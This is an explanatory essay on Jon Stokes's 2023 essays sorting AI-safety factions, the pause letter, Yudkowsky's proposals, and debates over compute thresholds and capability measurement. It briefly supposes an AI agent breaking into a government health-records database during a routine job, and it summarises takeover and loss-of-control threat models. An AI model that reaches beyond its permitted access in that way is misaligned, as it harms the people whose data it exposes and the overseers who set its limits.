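# Jon Stokes on the factions in AI safety and the politics of existential risk

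## Jon Stokes and the 2023 call to pause AI

Jon Stokes is an American technology writer and programmer who co-founded the news site Ars Technica. In the spring and summer of 2023 he wrote about the politics of artificial intelligence on his Substack. The main essay, *AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview* (2023), came out on 30 March, a day after more than a thousand researchers and technology executives asked AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months. Stokes thought the request made no sense. He also sorted the people arguing about it into camps, gave most of them rude names, and predicted that everyone would end up on one of two sides.

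The quarrel began with GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI released in mid-March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word from a vast amount of text and can then answer questions, write code or draft a contract. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, it could hold a human-like conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents.

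The speed of the improvement startled people who had been calm about AI until then. In *AI #5* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, gives the example of the economist Bryan Caplan. After ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier chatbot, got a D on one of his exams, Caplan bet that no AI would earn As on five of his last six exams by January 2029. Three months after the bet, GPT-4 got an A, and Caplan put his chance of winning at 10 to 15 per cent. In the week of the letter, OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected GPT-4 to outside services, including one that could access a user's e-mail.

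### Stokes as a writer on AI

Stokes and Ken Fisher started Ars Technica in 1998 and sold it to the magazine publisher Condé Nast ten years later. Big Think's *Jon Stokes*, an old contributor biography, lists a degree in computer engineering from Louisiana State University, two master's degrees in early Christian history from Harvard Divinity School, and a 2007 book on how microprocessors work, *Inside the Machine*. New York Encounter's *Jon Stokes*, a more recent biography from a cultural festival, describes him as a software engineer and former chief technology officer who co-founded Symbolic AI, a company that builds AI tools for publishers. So he has a commercial interest in AI, and in June 2023 he already counted himself among the people "building in and writing about AI".

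AI was a main subject of Stokes's newsletter from its start in 2021, when he spent much of his time on academic critics of the technology. By September 2022 he was publishing a series on how machine-learning systems generate text and images. When the pause letter appeared, he had some technical knowledge and was already at odds with some of AI's critics.

He is also a longtime gun-rights advocate. Hot Air's *Ars Technica co-founder takes a scientific look at AR-15's popularity* (2016) summarises an essay in which he explained why he "needs" an AR-15 rifle. He argued, partly from history, that a military origin does not make a gun unfit for civilians, since soldiers carried the lever-action Henry rifle in the Civil War long before deer hunters adopted it. Gun Culture 2.0's *What I'm Reading* (2019) named him in connection with the principals of Open Source Defense. The Firearm Blog's *TFB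 Behind The Gun Podcast #105* describes that group as defending gun rights for everyone, mostly online, while avoiding the usual party quarrels. Stokes draws on this background in *AI Safety*, where he calls himself "a 2A supporter", after the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, and introduces his complaint about the letter's wording by recalling fights over what counts as an assault weapon.

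On AI, Stokes calls himself "an accelerationist who thinks the answer is to keep building", and he places himself in the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. Its adherents want AI built faster and expect further progress to remedy any harm AI does. In the same essay, though, he worried about AI accidents that could kill a lot of people. Upcarta's *jonstokes(\.com|\.eth)* reproduces his profile line, which includes the word "Doomer". In AI circles the word usually means someone who expects AI to end humanity, but the line does not connect it with AI, and his essays make it very unlikely that he means it that way.

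### What the two sides feared and hoped for

Accelerationists were arguing mainly with people who feared artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nobody had built one in March 2023, but they feared that a successor to GPT-4 might become one, that it or its successors might go on to far surpass people, and that nobody would know how to give it goals that match people's. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a future in which people survive but are controlled by machines they cannot overrule.

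People also disagree about how much warning there would be, and Stokes uses the terms "fast take-off" and "slow take-off" throughout his essay to describe this dispute. By a fast take-off he means a jump from systems like GPT-4 to a "godlike AGI" so sudden that nobody could prepare for it. In a slow take-off, progress stays steady and predictable for a long period, and society adjusts to each new ability as it arrives. A slow take-off would let people release a system, watch it fail and repair it, as most engineers do, whereas a fast one would require safeguards to exist before anyone had seen what they guard against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he feared a fast take-off, and Stokes cites the interview as evidence that OpenAI was deliberately releasing its models in small steps.

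Much of the worry about existential risk came from effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good. A number of them had concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was a top priority. Effective accelerationists chose their name to mock effective altruism. Stokes wrote that if he met members of both movements at a party, he could not tell them apart without asking about AI. Mowshowitz, who does fear extinction, agreed. He said people like him want to halt a few specific lines of research, above all AI, and are accelerationists about nearly everything else.

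### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but was released on 29 March. Its central demand is that all AI labs immediately pause, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs cannot arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

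The letter gives most of its reasons in four rhetorical questions, which ask whether people should let machines fill information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". Only the last two concern existential risk as such. The letter cites OpenAI's own remark that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and says that point has come. Its precedents for stopping a technology include human cloning and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

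During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, to ensure that systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Alongside that, the letter wanted developers and policymakers to speed up the creation of permanent institutions:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
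- watermarks and records of origin, to separate real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

This second part of the letter was arguably the more ambitious, because a regulator that tracks computing power would not expire after six months as the pause would. The letter also says that powerful systems should be developed only "once we are confident that their effects will be ...". That requirement has no time limit, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build such a system.

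Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted on the day the letter appeared that it explained neither how to define a model's "power" nor how anyone would verify a pause. The lack of a definition of power became the centre of Stokes's case against the letter. Two days later the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which said that the pause would not ban AI research in general or products already for sale. It also described the target as models "larger than GPT-4". This introduced size, a criterion the letter had not used, which is easier to measure than power but not equivalent to it.

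The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Elon Musk signed the letter, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who were both running AI companies, also signed. The most eminent scientist to sign was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural-network methods behind GPT-4. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023), from Mila, the research institute he founded, confirms his signature. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, more than 1,800 by 31 March and eventually 31,810.

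People who agreed on little else objected at once. Andrew Ng, another well-known machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He said that only governments could enforce it and that having them do so would be bad policy. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Kahn also quotes, thought the letter would feed hype about AI and help the companies it was meant to restrain. He was worried about mistakes by existing models once they were connected to the internet. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google's ethical AI team, had a particular grievance because the letter's first footnote cites a paper she had written with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and another colleague on the dangers of large language models. She told Reuters that the letter ignored "active harms right now", and Bender and Gebru attacked it on Twitter. Tegmark answered that both short-term and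 long-term risks deserved attention and that citing a paper did not imply that its writers supported the letter.

### Yudkowsky's article in Time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superhuman AI for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an article published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

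His argument was roughly that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI much more intelligent than people and indifferent to them would use the world, including human bodies, for its own purposes. He believed people would lose any contest with it. Engineers make other technologies safe by studying and correcting failures, but he argued that the first serious failure of such an AI would kill the engineers too. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach GPT-4, and he thought making superhuman AI safe might well take at least half as long, so he considered a six-month pause far too short for a problem that could take thirty years or more.

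So he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the specialised chips used to train these models), track every GPU sold, and set a ceiling on computing power that would fall as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

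Those two passages drew most of the attention. Stokes summed them up by saying that the leader of one wing of the debate was now "calling for airstrikes on datacenters". In notes added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky replied to critics who accused him of inciting violence. He wrote that he had meant lawful force, the kind that backs any treaty or tax, and that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by the other side. He conceded that striking a country that had signed no agreement would be extraordinary, and offered Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan. The article does include airstrikes, but as the last step in enforcing an agreement between states, and the letter's signatories had not endorsed them.

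### The essays of 2023

Stokes had been drafting "AI Safety: An Ethnography" for some weeks when the letter appeared, and he reworked the piece around it. He published two more posts on the subject in June. By then the discussion had moved from a voluntary pause to legislation. On 16 May Altman told a US Senate committee that America needed a new agency to license the most capable AI systems (Wheeler 2023). On 30 May he and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023).

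The three posts, with the dates that Stokes's front page gives for the last two, are these:

- "AI Safety: A Technical & Ethnographic Overview", 30 March 2023. It argues that the pause letter contradicts itself, and then describes the camps.
- "How To Regulate AI, If You Must", 22 June 2023. It accepts that rules are coming and tries to influence them. The opening, which RealClearBooks' *How To Regulate AI, If You Must* (2023) reprinted the next day, predicts that the first attempt will certainly be a "net negative for humanity".
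- "To De-Risk AI, The Government Must Accelerate Knowledge Production", 30 June 2023. Its subtitle describes it as a guest post on AI risks short of the existential kind.

The last is a guest post, although the front page lists only Stokes's name beside it, so its argument shows what he chose to publish and not necessarily what he believed. The next post on the page dates from April 2025 and is about practical work with language models. He returned to the larger question that September with "Why I Am Agnostic About AGI & ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). In the subtitle, he says that neither he nor anyone else knows whether such systems are possible or when they might come.

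## The camps Stokes distinguished

In *AI Safety*, Stokes offers a theory of how people choose sides on AI. He calls AI safety a "scissor", an idea that splits an existing group into people strongly for it and people strongly against it. The word comes from *Sort by Controversial*, a 2018 short story by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a computer program writes sentences that turn friends into enemies.

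Stokes thinks people come to AI with loyalties from older political fights. At first, while they are still learning what the argument is about, they look for the side their friends are on. Then they find that the older fights are little help. They can either change allies based on what they think about AI, or keep their old friends and enemies and, as he puts it, "tweet through it". He thought the people who signed and promoted the letter had mostly changed allies.

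Stokes's evidence comes largely from his own Twitter feed. On the day he wrote, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller was backing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry whom Stokes calls "woke". A far-left user was attacking both men because he or she feared that a technocratic elite would end up controlling AI. Stokes, who describes himself as anti-woke, cheered for the far-left user. The essay draws on no survey or count, so "ethnographic" in its title means something like a well-placed participant's field notes.

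In a thread announcing the essay, Stokes added that AI safety was "a weird sort of scissor". People who argue about assault weapons have seen guns, but nobody has seen artificial general intelligence (AGI), so people who argue about it have to imagine it first and then decide whether what they imagined is a friend or an enemy. In a conversation he invents to illustrate this, an x-risker has seen a chatbot give instructions for robbing a bank and imagines a stronger one explaining how to build a nuclear bomb. Stokes has been looking at AI-made pictures of the rapper Snoop Dogg and sees a force for good. Neither can refute the other, because there is no AGI to check against.

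That is a fair point about AGI, but it doesn't fit phishing or a medical program that gives bad advice very well. People could observe or test these problems in 2023, and many of the people he goes on to describe were worried about problems like them.

### The safetyists

Stokes uses "safetyists" for everyone, including himself, who voices some worry about AI safety. He divides them by what they fear.

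Stokes defines the language police as people who worry that language models will "say mean words", spread disinformation, or help people carry out phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and other manipulation on a large scale. He includes Marcus and most of the campaigners against disinformation and for diversity in the media and universities, who in his view hold comfortable jobs telling other people which words to avoid. The label is much narrower than the definition, which also covers a bank's security officer who worries about automated fraud but has no interest in policing anyone's vocabulary.

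Technology companies' "trust and safety" teams deal with abuse, fraud and disinformation on their platforms. The March essay has no separate camp for these people, but their work matches the worries Stokes assigns to the language police, so they belong in that camp under his scheme. He still used the label in June. In tweets that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #17* (2023), Stokes complained that every comfortable establishment job on AI went to "language police" alarmists or to doomers, and he also called the first group "anti-disinformation" campaigners.

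The Chernobylists take their name from the 1986 nuclear accident in Soviet Ukraine. They fear what will happen when people connect models that nobody fully understands to real systems, especially critical or armed ones. Stokes counts himself among them, along with David Chapman, a writer and former AI researcher. The accident they have in mind would kill many people, and it could be a spectacular industrial failure or a slow disaster that hardly anyone notices, such as a medical model getting certain drug interactions wrong. Stokes thinks toxic language is trivial and fears of mass disinformation are overblown, and he dismisses the worry about extinction as "sci-fi nonsense".

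Stokes first defined X-riskers as people who are "absolutely convinced" that humanity is doomed the moment an AGI appears. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he places many others among effective altruists and rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Yudkowsky comes close to fitting this definition, but his article in TIME was about superhuman AI, not every possible AGI.

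By 11.30 on the morning of publication, Stokes had added a bracketed correction, leaving the phrase "sci-fi nonsense" just above it. He accepted that certain, instant doom was an extreme position, though a prominent one, and that many x-riskers think there is a significant chance of catastrophe, large enough to justify slowing or stopping work on AGI. The correction matters because showing that people might survive is enough to answer someone who is certain of doom, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten can agree that survival is likely and still want to stop.

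Stokes calls the language police and the x-riskers old enemies in the culture war who find each other's fears stupid. They had come together temporarily because both wanted AI regulated or slowed. Chernobylists, he says, agree on the danger but differ widely about what to do.

### Boomers and Intelligence Deniers

Stokes uses "boomers" for people of any age who have not yet noticed that the old political quarrels fit AI badly. They decide what to think based on who is involved.

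Blue Boomers, on the left, see that Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk are capitalists and conclude that AI is a tool of right-wing corporate power. They also resent what image and text generators are doing to independent artists and writers. Red Boomers think AI is a tool of "woke" corporate power, because they see the technology companies as woke and the same three men as sexual degenerates. They object to the amount of pornography in AI art groups, and some reason that anything intelligent but not human must be an angel or a demon, and conclude that AI is a demon. Both groups dislike longtermism, the view that decisions now should give heavy weight to the welfare of people in the far future. Stokes doesn't attribute a distinct policy to either group.

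This is satire, and Stokes names no actual Boomer. It also mixes a habit of mind with substantive complaints. An illustrator who thinks a company used her pictures without paying has a grievance about AI whichever party she votes for. Stokes concedes that blue Boomers overlap heavily with the language police, and says he separates them because the language police have positions in media and academia.

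Stokes saves the Intelligence Deniers for last and calls them the most interesting. He describes them as a single clique with followers in the press and universities, and names two members: Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google forced her out of its ethical AI team.

The argument behind the name goes like this. Suppose someone thinks that IQ is a racist fiction, and that any test which ranks people by intelligence, including the entrance exams for law and medical schools, serves a colonial project. That person will have trouble joining an effort to measure the intelligence of machines. They can object to offensive output, but they have to leave the conversation when it turns to models with dangerous, superhuman abilities. Stokes adds a list of what he takes the group to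 believe:

- "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for statistical trickery;
- making models act like people is dehumanising;
- a technical repair for a biased system only protects the status quo, and the real remedy is to remake society;
- to say that a model "hallucinates" insults the mentally ill.

The argument has a gap, because a person can reject IQ as a measure of people and still test whether a model writes working code or recommends the right drug dose. Stokes has doubts about measurement too. He remarks that Altman could describe GPT-4's progress only by citing tests whose value people already disputed. Stokes regards measuring machine intelligence as unfinished work, but he thinks Bender and Gebru regard it as illegitimate. If he is right about them, the disagreement is real but smaller than the name implies.

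Gebru and Bender replied to the letter on 31 March, the day after his essay came out, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), written with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought fearmongering and hype had buried them. They cared about harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for their products' output.

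Stokes's portrait is partly accurate. The four did dismiss "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, blame the profit motive, and call longtermism a dangerous ideology. Stokes had also accused Gebru of spreading conspiracy theories that the quest for AGI is a eugenics project. She does hold a view of that kind, and she later argued for it at length with the philosopher Émile Torres in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which traces the ambition to build AGI to movements with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The rest of the portrait fits badly. Disclosure rules and corporate liability are ordinary regulation, far short of remaking society, and the case for them does not depend on any opinion about IQ. Stokes also has no camp for people whose main complaints are about labour, data and concentrated power.

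### Cases that fit badly

Stokes himself raises the case of Chapman, who fears the same accidents he does but wants AI development to slow down, while Stokes wants it to go on. Stokes calls this "a debate for another day". But the pause letter was a dispute about policy, and you can't tell which side of it someone was on from knowing that they are a Chernobylist.

Chapman seems not to have minded where Stokes put him. On the day the essay came out, Chapman (2023) recommended it on Twitter as an "excellent survey of positions, and the tribes-in-formation adopting them", and said that nobody knew what to think about AI, although many people had strong opinions. Another early reader found the essay fun and timely but disagreed with half of it.

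Stokes puts Marcus in the language camp and explains his support for the letter as part of the temporary truce between the language police and the x-riskers. But Marcus is harder to place, because much of what he says in public is about reliability. *AI #17* reports him asking which of two chatbot blunders was more embarrassing for anyone who thought trustworthy AI was near. Someone who thinks these systems are unreliable has an obvious reason to share the Chernobylists' worry and want them kept out of hospitals and power stations. Arvind Narayanan, who opposed the letter, had a similar worry, so Stokes's own fear appears among academic critics both for and against a pause.

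A reader who commented under *AI Safety* went further and asked why anyone should have to choose between Chernobylism and the fear of extinction. The reader thought Chernobylism was "obviously correct" and some AI catastrophes were all but certain, but also argued that if an AI that killed everyone would be as bad as a million Chernobyls, the possibility was extremely serious as long as it was "not obviously dismissible". Stokes's scheme has no category for someone who holds both views, although the position is consistent and probably common. If a model causes a fatal accident because nobody understood it, the accident is also some evidence that people do not know how to control such models.

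Both readings can easily fit the same event. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a government database of health records during a routine job. A Chernobylist would blame the decision to let poorly understood software act on real systems. An x-risker would see a machine that went where nobody wanted it to go, and would ask what happens when the machine is much more capable. If the damage were small, the break-in would do little to settle which of them was right about the scale of the danger. It would also alarm people who care about the privacy of health records, a concern that is not on Stokes's list of fears.

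The people who build AI also fit poorly into the scheme. When Stokes complained in June that doomers and language police held all the establishment posts, Mowshowitz answered that the heads of the three big laboratories had signed the same warnings as the supposed cultists. Those laboratory heads are x-riskers by the corrected definition, but they are also the people Stokes hoped to defend.

### Whether the hostility is mutual

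Outside Stokes's essay, people usually call his language police and Intelligence Deniers "AI ethics" and reserve "AI safety" for the x-riskers. Stokes describes the language police and the x-riskers as equally contemptuous of each other. Others think most of the contempt comes from the ethics side. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a safety researcher imagines future historians puzzling over a period when the ethics people hated the safety people because they took them for accelerationists, the accelerationists hated them because they took them for ethicists, and the safety people wanted to be friends with everybody. The reader who commented on Stokes's essay had met people with reasonable near-term worries who treated anyone with longer-term ones as "beneath contempt".

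Both accounts come from people who take the risk of extinction seriously, which is a reason to discount them somewhat. There is also scorn in the other direction. *AI #17* reproduces a tweet in which the physicist Jess Riedel compared President Biden's June 2023 meeting with a group of prominent technology critics to Roosevelt consulting physicists from outside the Manhattan Project about radium paint. The comparison treats discrimination and disinformation as side issues while others build something much more dangerous.

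People on both sides also remember not being believed. The same newsletter reports that Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had described years of bullying and silencing of people who spoke about extinction. It also quotes Deborah Raji, who studies bias in AI systems, asking whether the x-risk camp knew how many years of research it had taken to persuade people that models might be biased at all. She was annoyed that they now expected to be believed because of famous signatures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied that after a decade of hearing that nobody serious believed in catastrophic risk, he thought it fair to point out that serious people did. These accounts suggest ill feeling on both sides, though they don't show which side is more hostile.

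### Other ways of drawing the map

Other opponents of AI regulation have described the factions much as Stokes does. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* separates those who fear extinction from factions worried about misinformation and algorithmic bias. It says the latter really want chatbots censored so that they say nothing politically inconvenient, a description as dismissive as Stokes's "language police".

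Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, sorted people by motive and language. In *AI Risks* (2023), they describe doomsayers, who talk about extinction; reformers, who talk about present harms; and warriors, who talk about national security and competition with China. They warn that lawmakers who miss the subtext, which may be business revenue or military advantage, will also miss the real consequences of their decisions. Stokes was watching arguments on Twitter in March 2023, and he has no group like the warriors, leaving out generals and officials who want AI built quickly for reasons unrelated to the culture war. But he separates the fear of accidents from the fear of extinction, which Schneier and Sanders do not.

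Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the split between ethics and safety a false binary, and one of their headings reads "There are more than two camps". They argue that believing the camps are at war shapes how people frame the debate and how much those who work on AI trust one another. They worried that describing the stereotype would spread it, so they told readers short of time to skip that section and go straight to the rebuttal. Stokes avoided the binary by describing more than two camps, but their concern about trust still applies to him because he gave nearly every camp except his own a name its members would reject.

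The philosophical paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety as the effort to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems, which removes several of the divisions Stokes drew. Under this definition, bias, misinformation and privacy belong to the subject as fully as the control of advanced AI does, and people should judge each piece of work on its merits. Stokes's broad use of "safetyist" is surprisingly close to this. He grouped Marcus, Chapman and Yudkowsky together, though many people in the field would not have, and then ridiculed two of the three for their fears.

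## The case against regulating AI for existential risk

In *AI Safety*, Stokes promises that he isn't about to do what gun owners do when somebody proposes to ban assault weapons, which is to bury the proposal under questions of definition. He raises a question of definition anyway, because he thinks that in AI the way to measure progress is "the whole ballgame". His argument against the pause letter owes little to his sketch of the camps. It has five premises:

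1. Nobody has ever seen an AGI, so people on both sides are judging machines they have imagined.
2. Nobody has an agreed way to tell whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4".
3. A cap on the size of models, or on the chips that train them, would miss other ways of making models more capable. If only some countries enforced it, it could even help to cause a fast take-off.
4. Many small improvements can add up to a large one, and no government could stop them without great intrusion.
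5. The work of measuring and explaining models also helps to improve them.

He concludes that the demand makes sense only as a call to halt all AI development, which the signatories had not made. He compares the demand to telling carmakers to stop building faster cars until somebody works out what speed is.

### A danger nobody has seen

Stokes thought that people who worried about AGI talked about nuclear weapons because they had no actual AGI to point to. He proposed a "Stokes's Law", under which any online discussion of AI safety that goes on long enough will include a nuclear comparison. In his experience, the comparison never convinced anyone who wasn't already convinced. He also argued that if people are only imagining godlike machines, they could just as well imagine one that loves us and tells us how to live forever.

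People sometimes have to judge a danger before anyone has seen it, though. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Their calculations showed, by a wide margin, that it could not. Yudkowsky cited the episode in the spring of 2023, in a list of seventeen reasons for thinking AGI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Much of the list contrasts the two. Scientists understand how a bomb works and can calculate its power before they set it off, and a bomb does not copy or improve itself. He complained that nobody could do a comparable calculation for AGI.

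That only partly supports Stokes, because without a calculation it is hard to justify confidence in either doom or safety. The loving machine doesn't help him much, since Yudkowsky feared an indifferent machine, not a hostile one. Stokes would need some reason to think that a machine would easily come to care about people, and his collection of Snoop Dogg pictures is the closest he comes to offering one.

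### What "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean

Stokes took his evidence about measurement from Altman's interview with Lex Fridman. Altman said that OpenAI had not published GPT-4's parameter count (the number of adjustable values in the network, a common measure of size) because it was no longer a straightforward guide to ability. The gains over GPT-3, he said, came from many small improvements, from the choice of training data to the tuning that follows training. OpenAI was still assessing those gains and had opened its testing tools to the public to get help. Stokes reasoned that if OpenAI couldn't say how much more powerful GPT-4 was than GPT-3, nobody could say what would count as more powerful than GPT-4.

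In the same interview, Altman said that GPT-4's performance hadn't surprised him because it followed certain laws. Stokes couldn't see how a model could be both predictable and hard to measure, and he ended a postscript by asking his readers to explain it. About twenty minutes after publishing, he found the answer in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The company had trained smaller models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power and used their results to predict some of what the full model would do.

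The method is to train a series of small models, plot each one's score against the computing power used to train it, and extend the curve. OpenAI used it to forecast GPT-4's error in predicting the next piece of text in a body of computer code and its success rate on a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to forecast. On one test of reasoning about bets, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well.

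Stokes thought this solved a puzzle and didn't revise his main argument, but it weakens that argument. An engineer who can predict a car's top speed from a scale model knows what speed is. OpenAI lacked a single figure for overall ability and an accepted way to infer danger from test scores, but that is a smaller gap than the one Stokes described. A regulator could, for instance, require a lab to use small runs to forecast a model's scores on dangerous tasks, and to cancel the big run if the forecast exceeded a set limit.

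The letter contained nothing so exact, and Stokes was right to complain. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on a pause. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they couldn't agree on what "pause" meant.

Legislators often have to define vague terms, as Congress did with Stokes's own example, assault weapons. The 1994 federal ban listed some guns by make and model and defined others by their features. This turned a disputed phrase into a rule that courts could apply, but manufacturers could get around it by removing a feature and selling much the same rifle.

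The best-known attempt at a single figure for AI came later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR says that horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach as much as 27 hours. For work of that kind, at least, "more powerful than" now has a fairly clear meaning.

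As the title indicates, though, METR is finding the measurement harder. The 27-hour figure comes from new, more difficult tasks with checkable answers. To test a model that can do a day's work, somebody has to devise tasks that take longer than a day, time skilled people on them and find a way to mark the results. A legal limit written in hours could become impossible to apply just as models approached it. Stokes was wrong to suggest that nobody could measure progress, but the difficulty he noticed remains with models newer than GPT-4.

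A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes regulation that needs no such limit. It would treat AI like driving or medicine, with initial tests as a baseline, followed by continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in use. This approach suits the accidents Stokes fears but is poorly suited to the risk of extinction, because if the first serious failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to investigate it.

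### Whether OpenAI was holding back

In the postscript, Stokes also discusses a theory about OpenAI's strategy from Anton Troynikov, whom he had interviewed. Troynikov suspected that the company kept GPT-4's parameter count secret because the model was no bigger than GPT-3, and competitors who knew that would realise that OpenAI had found a better way to improve its models than making them bigger. Stokes found the theory more convincing the more he thought about it. He supposed that OpenAI was testing its other improvements on a modest model before building bigger ones again with GPT-5.

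In early April, Mowshowitz commented on Stokes's belief that OpenAI was deliberately slowing its progress to give society time to adjust. He agreed that the company could have pushed harder and appreciated that it hadn't. He also thought it might have been able to train a stronger GPT-4 if it had considered the extra computing power worth the cost. But he doubted that OpenAI had held the model back much beyond the delay for safety work, and he described its strategy as mostly "full speed ahead". His comments addressed the theory about OpenAI, not the argument against the pause.

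He seems to have been right. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI did not confirm the number, but if it is even close, GPT-4 was a large model.

### Caps on size and computing power

If ability comes from many sources, a cap on parameters or chips will miss some of them. The machine-learning researcher François Chollet held a similar view. He compared such caps to a limit on the number of transistors in electronics and said the idea "won't age well" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

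Stokes also argued that a cap could backfire. Suppose one country forbids very large training runs and another allows them. Researchers in the first country can't rely on scale, so they look for cleverer methods. When those methods reach the second country, labs there apply them to much larger runs, and their models suddenly become much more capable. Unless every country enforced the cap, it could contribute to a fast take-off.

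This could happen, but only if the cap leads to discoveries that researchers would not have made otherwise. Computing power is expensive, so labs look for efficient methods anyway. Stokes himself says that OpenAI made many such improvements in GPT-4, and no law limited that model's scale.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a simpler worry about uneven enforcement. If the United States paused and China did not, Chinese models would catch up with American ones and eventually pass them, and the risk might move to China without shrinking. Rather than give up, LawAI argues that any practical plan to slow AI needs a policy on China. It describes two that people in AI safety have proposed, which are to throttle China's AI development or to make a deal. The letter offered little on how to handle China beyond the phrase "all key actors".

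Legislators have meanwhile adopted computing power as a measure of risk. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), unless its developer can show otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10²⁶. The tenfold gap suggests that nobody derived either figure from a theory of danger.

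Stokes's objection applies less strongly to these laws than to a ban. A developer above the threshold must, for example, assess risks and report serious incidents, but may still train the model. If an efficient model falls below the threshold, the public learns less about it, whereas a moratorium with the same gap would fail to stop its development.

The drafters also anticipated some of the other routes. The European Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, on grounds such as its abilities or its number of users. California counts the computing power used in later fine-tuning. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered some smaller models trained on a large model's output. None of the three thresholds counts the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which has become a major way to improve results. Stokes was right that training compute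 is a poor measure of ability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, and using it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is.

### Policing small improvements

A government that wanted to prevent a leap made up of many small steps would have to watch for each step, and Stokes saw no way to do that without being "massively invasive". Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, discusses the harms of regulation at greater length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail or do damage, because they would concentrate power and might undo some of what societies gained from the Enlightenment. He recommends openness and wide consultation instead.

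Supporters of chip controls reply that they do not want to monitor researchers. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and a training cluster needs thousands of them, so a government could track large clusters and leave laptops and published ideas alone. Somebody might still discover a clever method on a small machine, but supporters think it would become dangerous only if a lab used it in a very large training run.

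That works as long as dangerous models need large clusters. If developers learn to train them over the internet on scattered chips, or ordinary hardware becomes good enough, governments will have to choose between watching everybody's computers and giving up control. So Stokes's claim about intrusion was too strong for the models of 2023, but it could become true.

### Measuring models and improving them

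Stokes thought a pause would have to stop all AI research or none of it. He expected someone to reply that labs could stop trying to make models more capable and spend the pause on measuring and explaining them. But he argued that this work is critical to "gain-of-function" research, a term he borrowed from virology for anything that increases a model's abilities. A lab that can measure an ability can see which changes improve it, and a lab that understands why a model fails can fix the problem.

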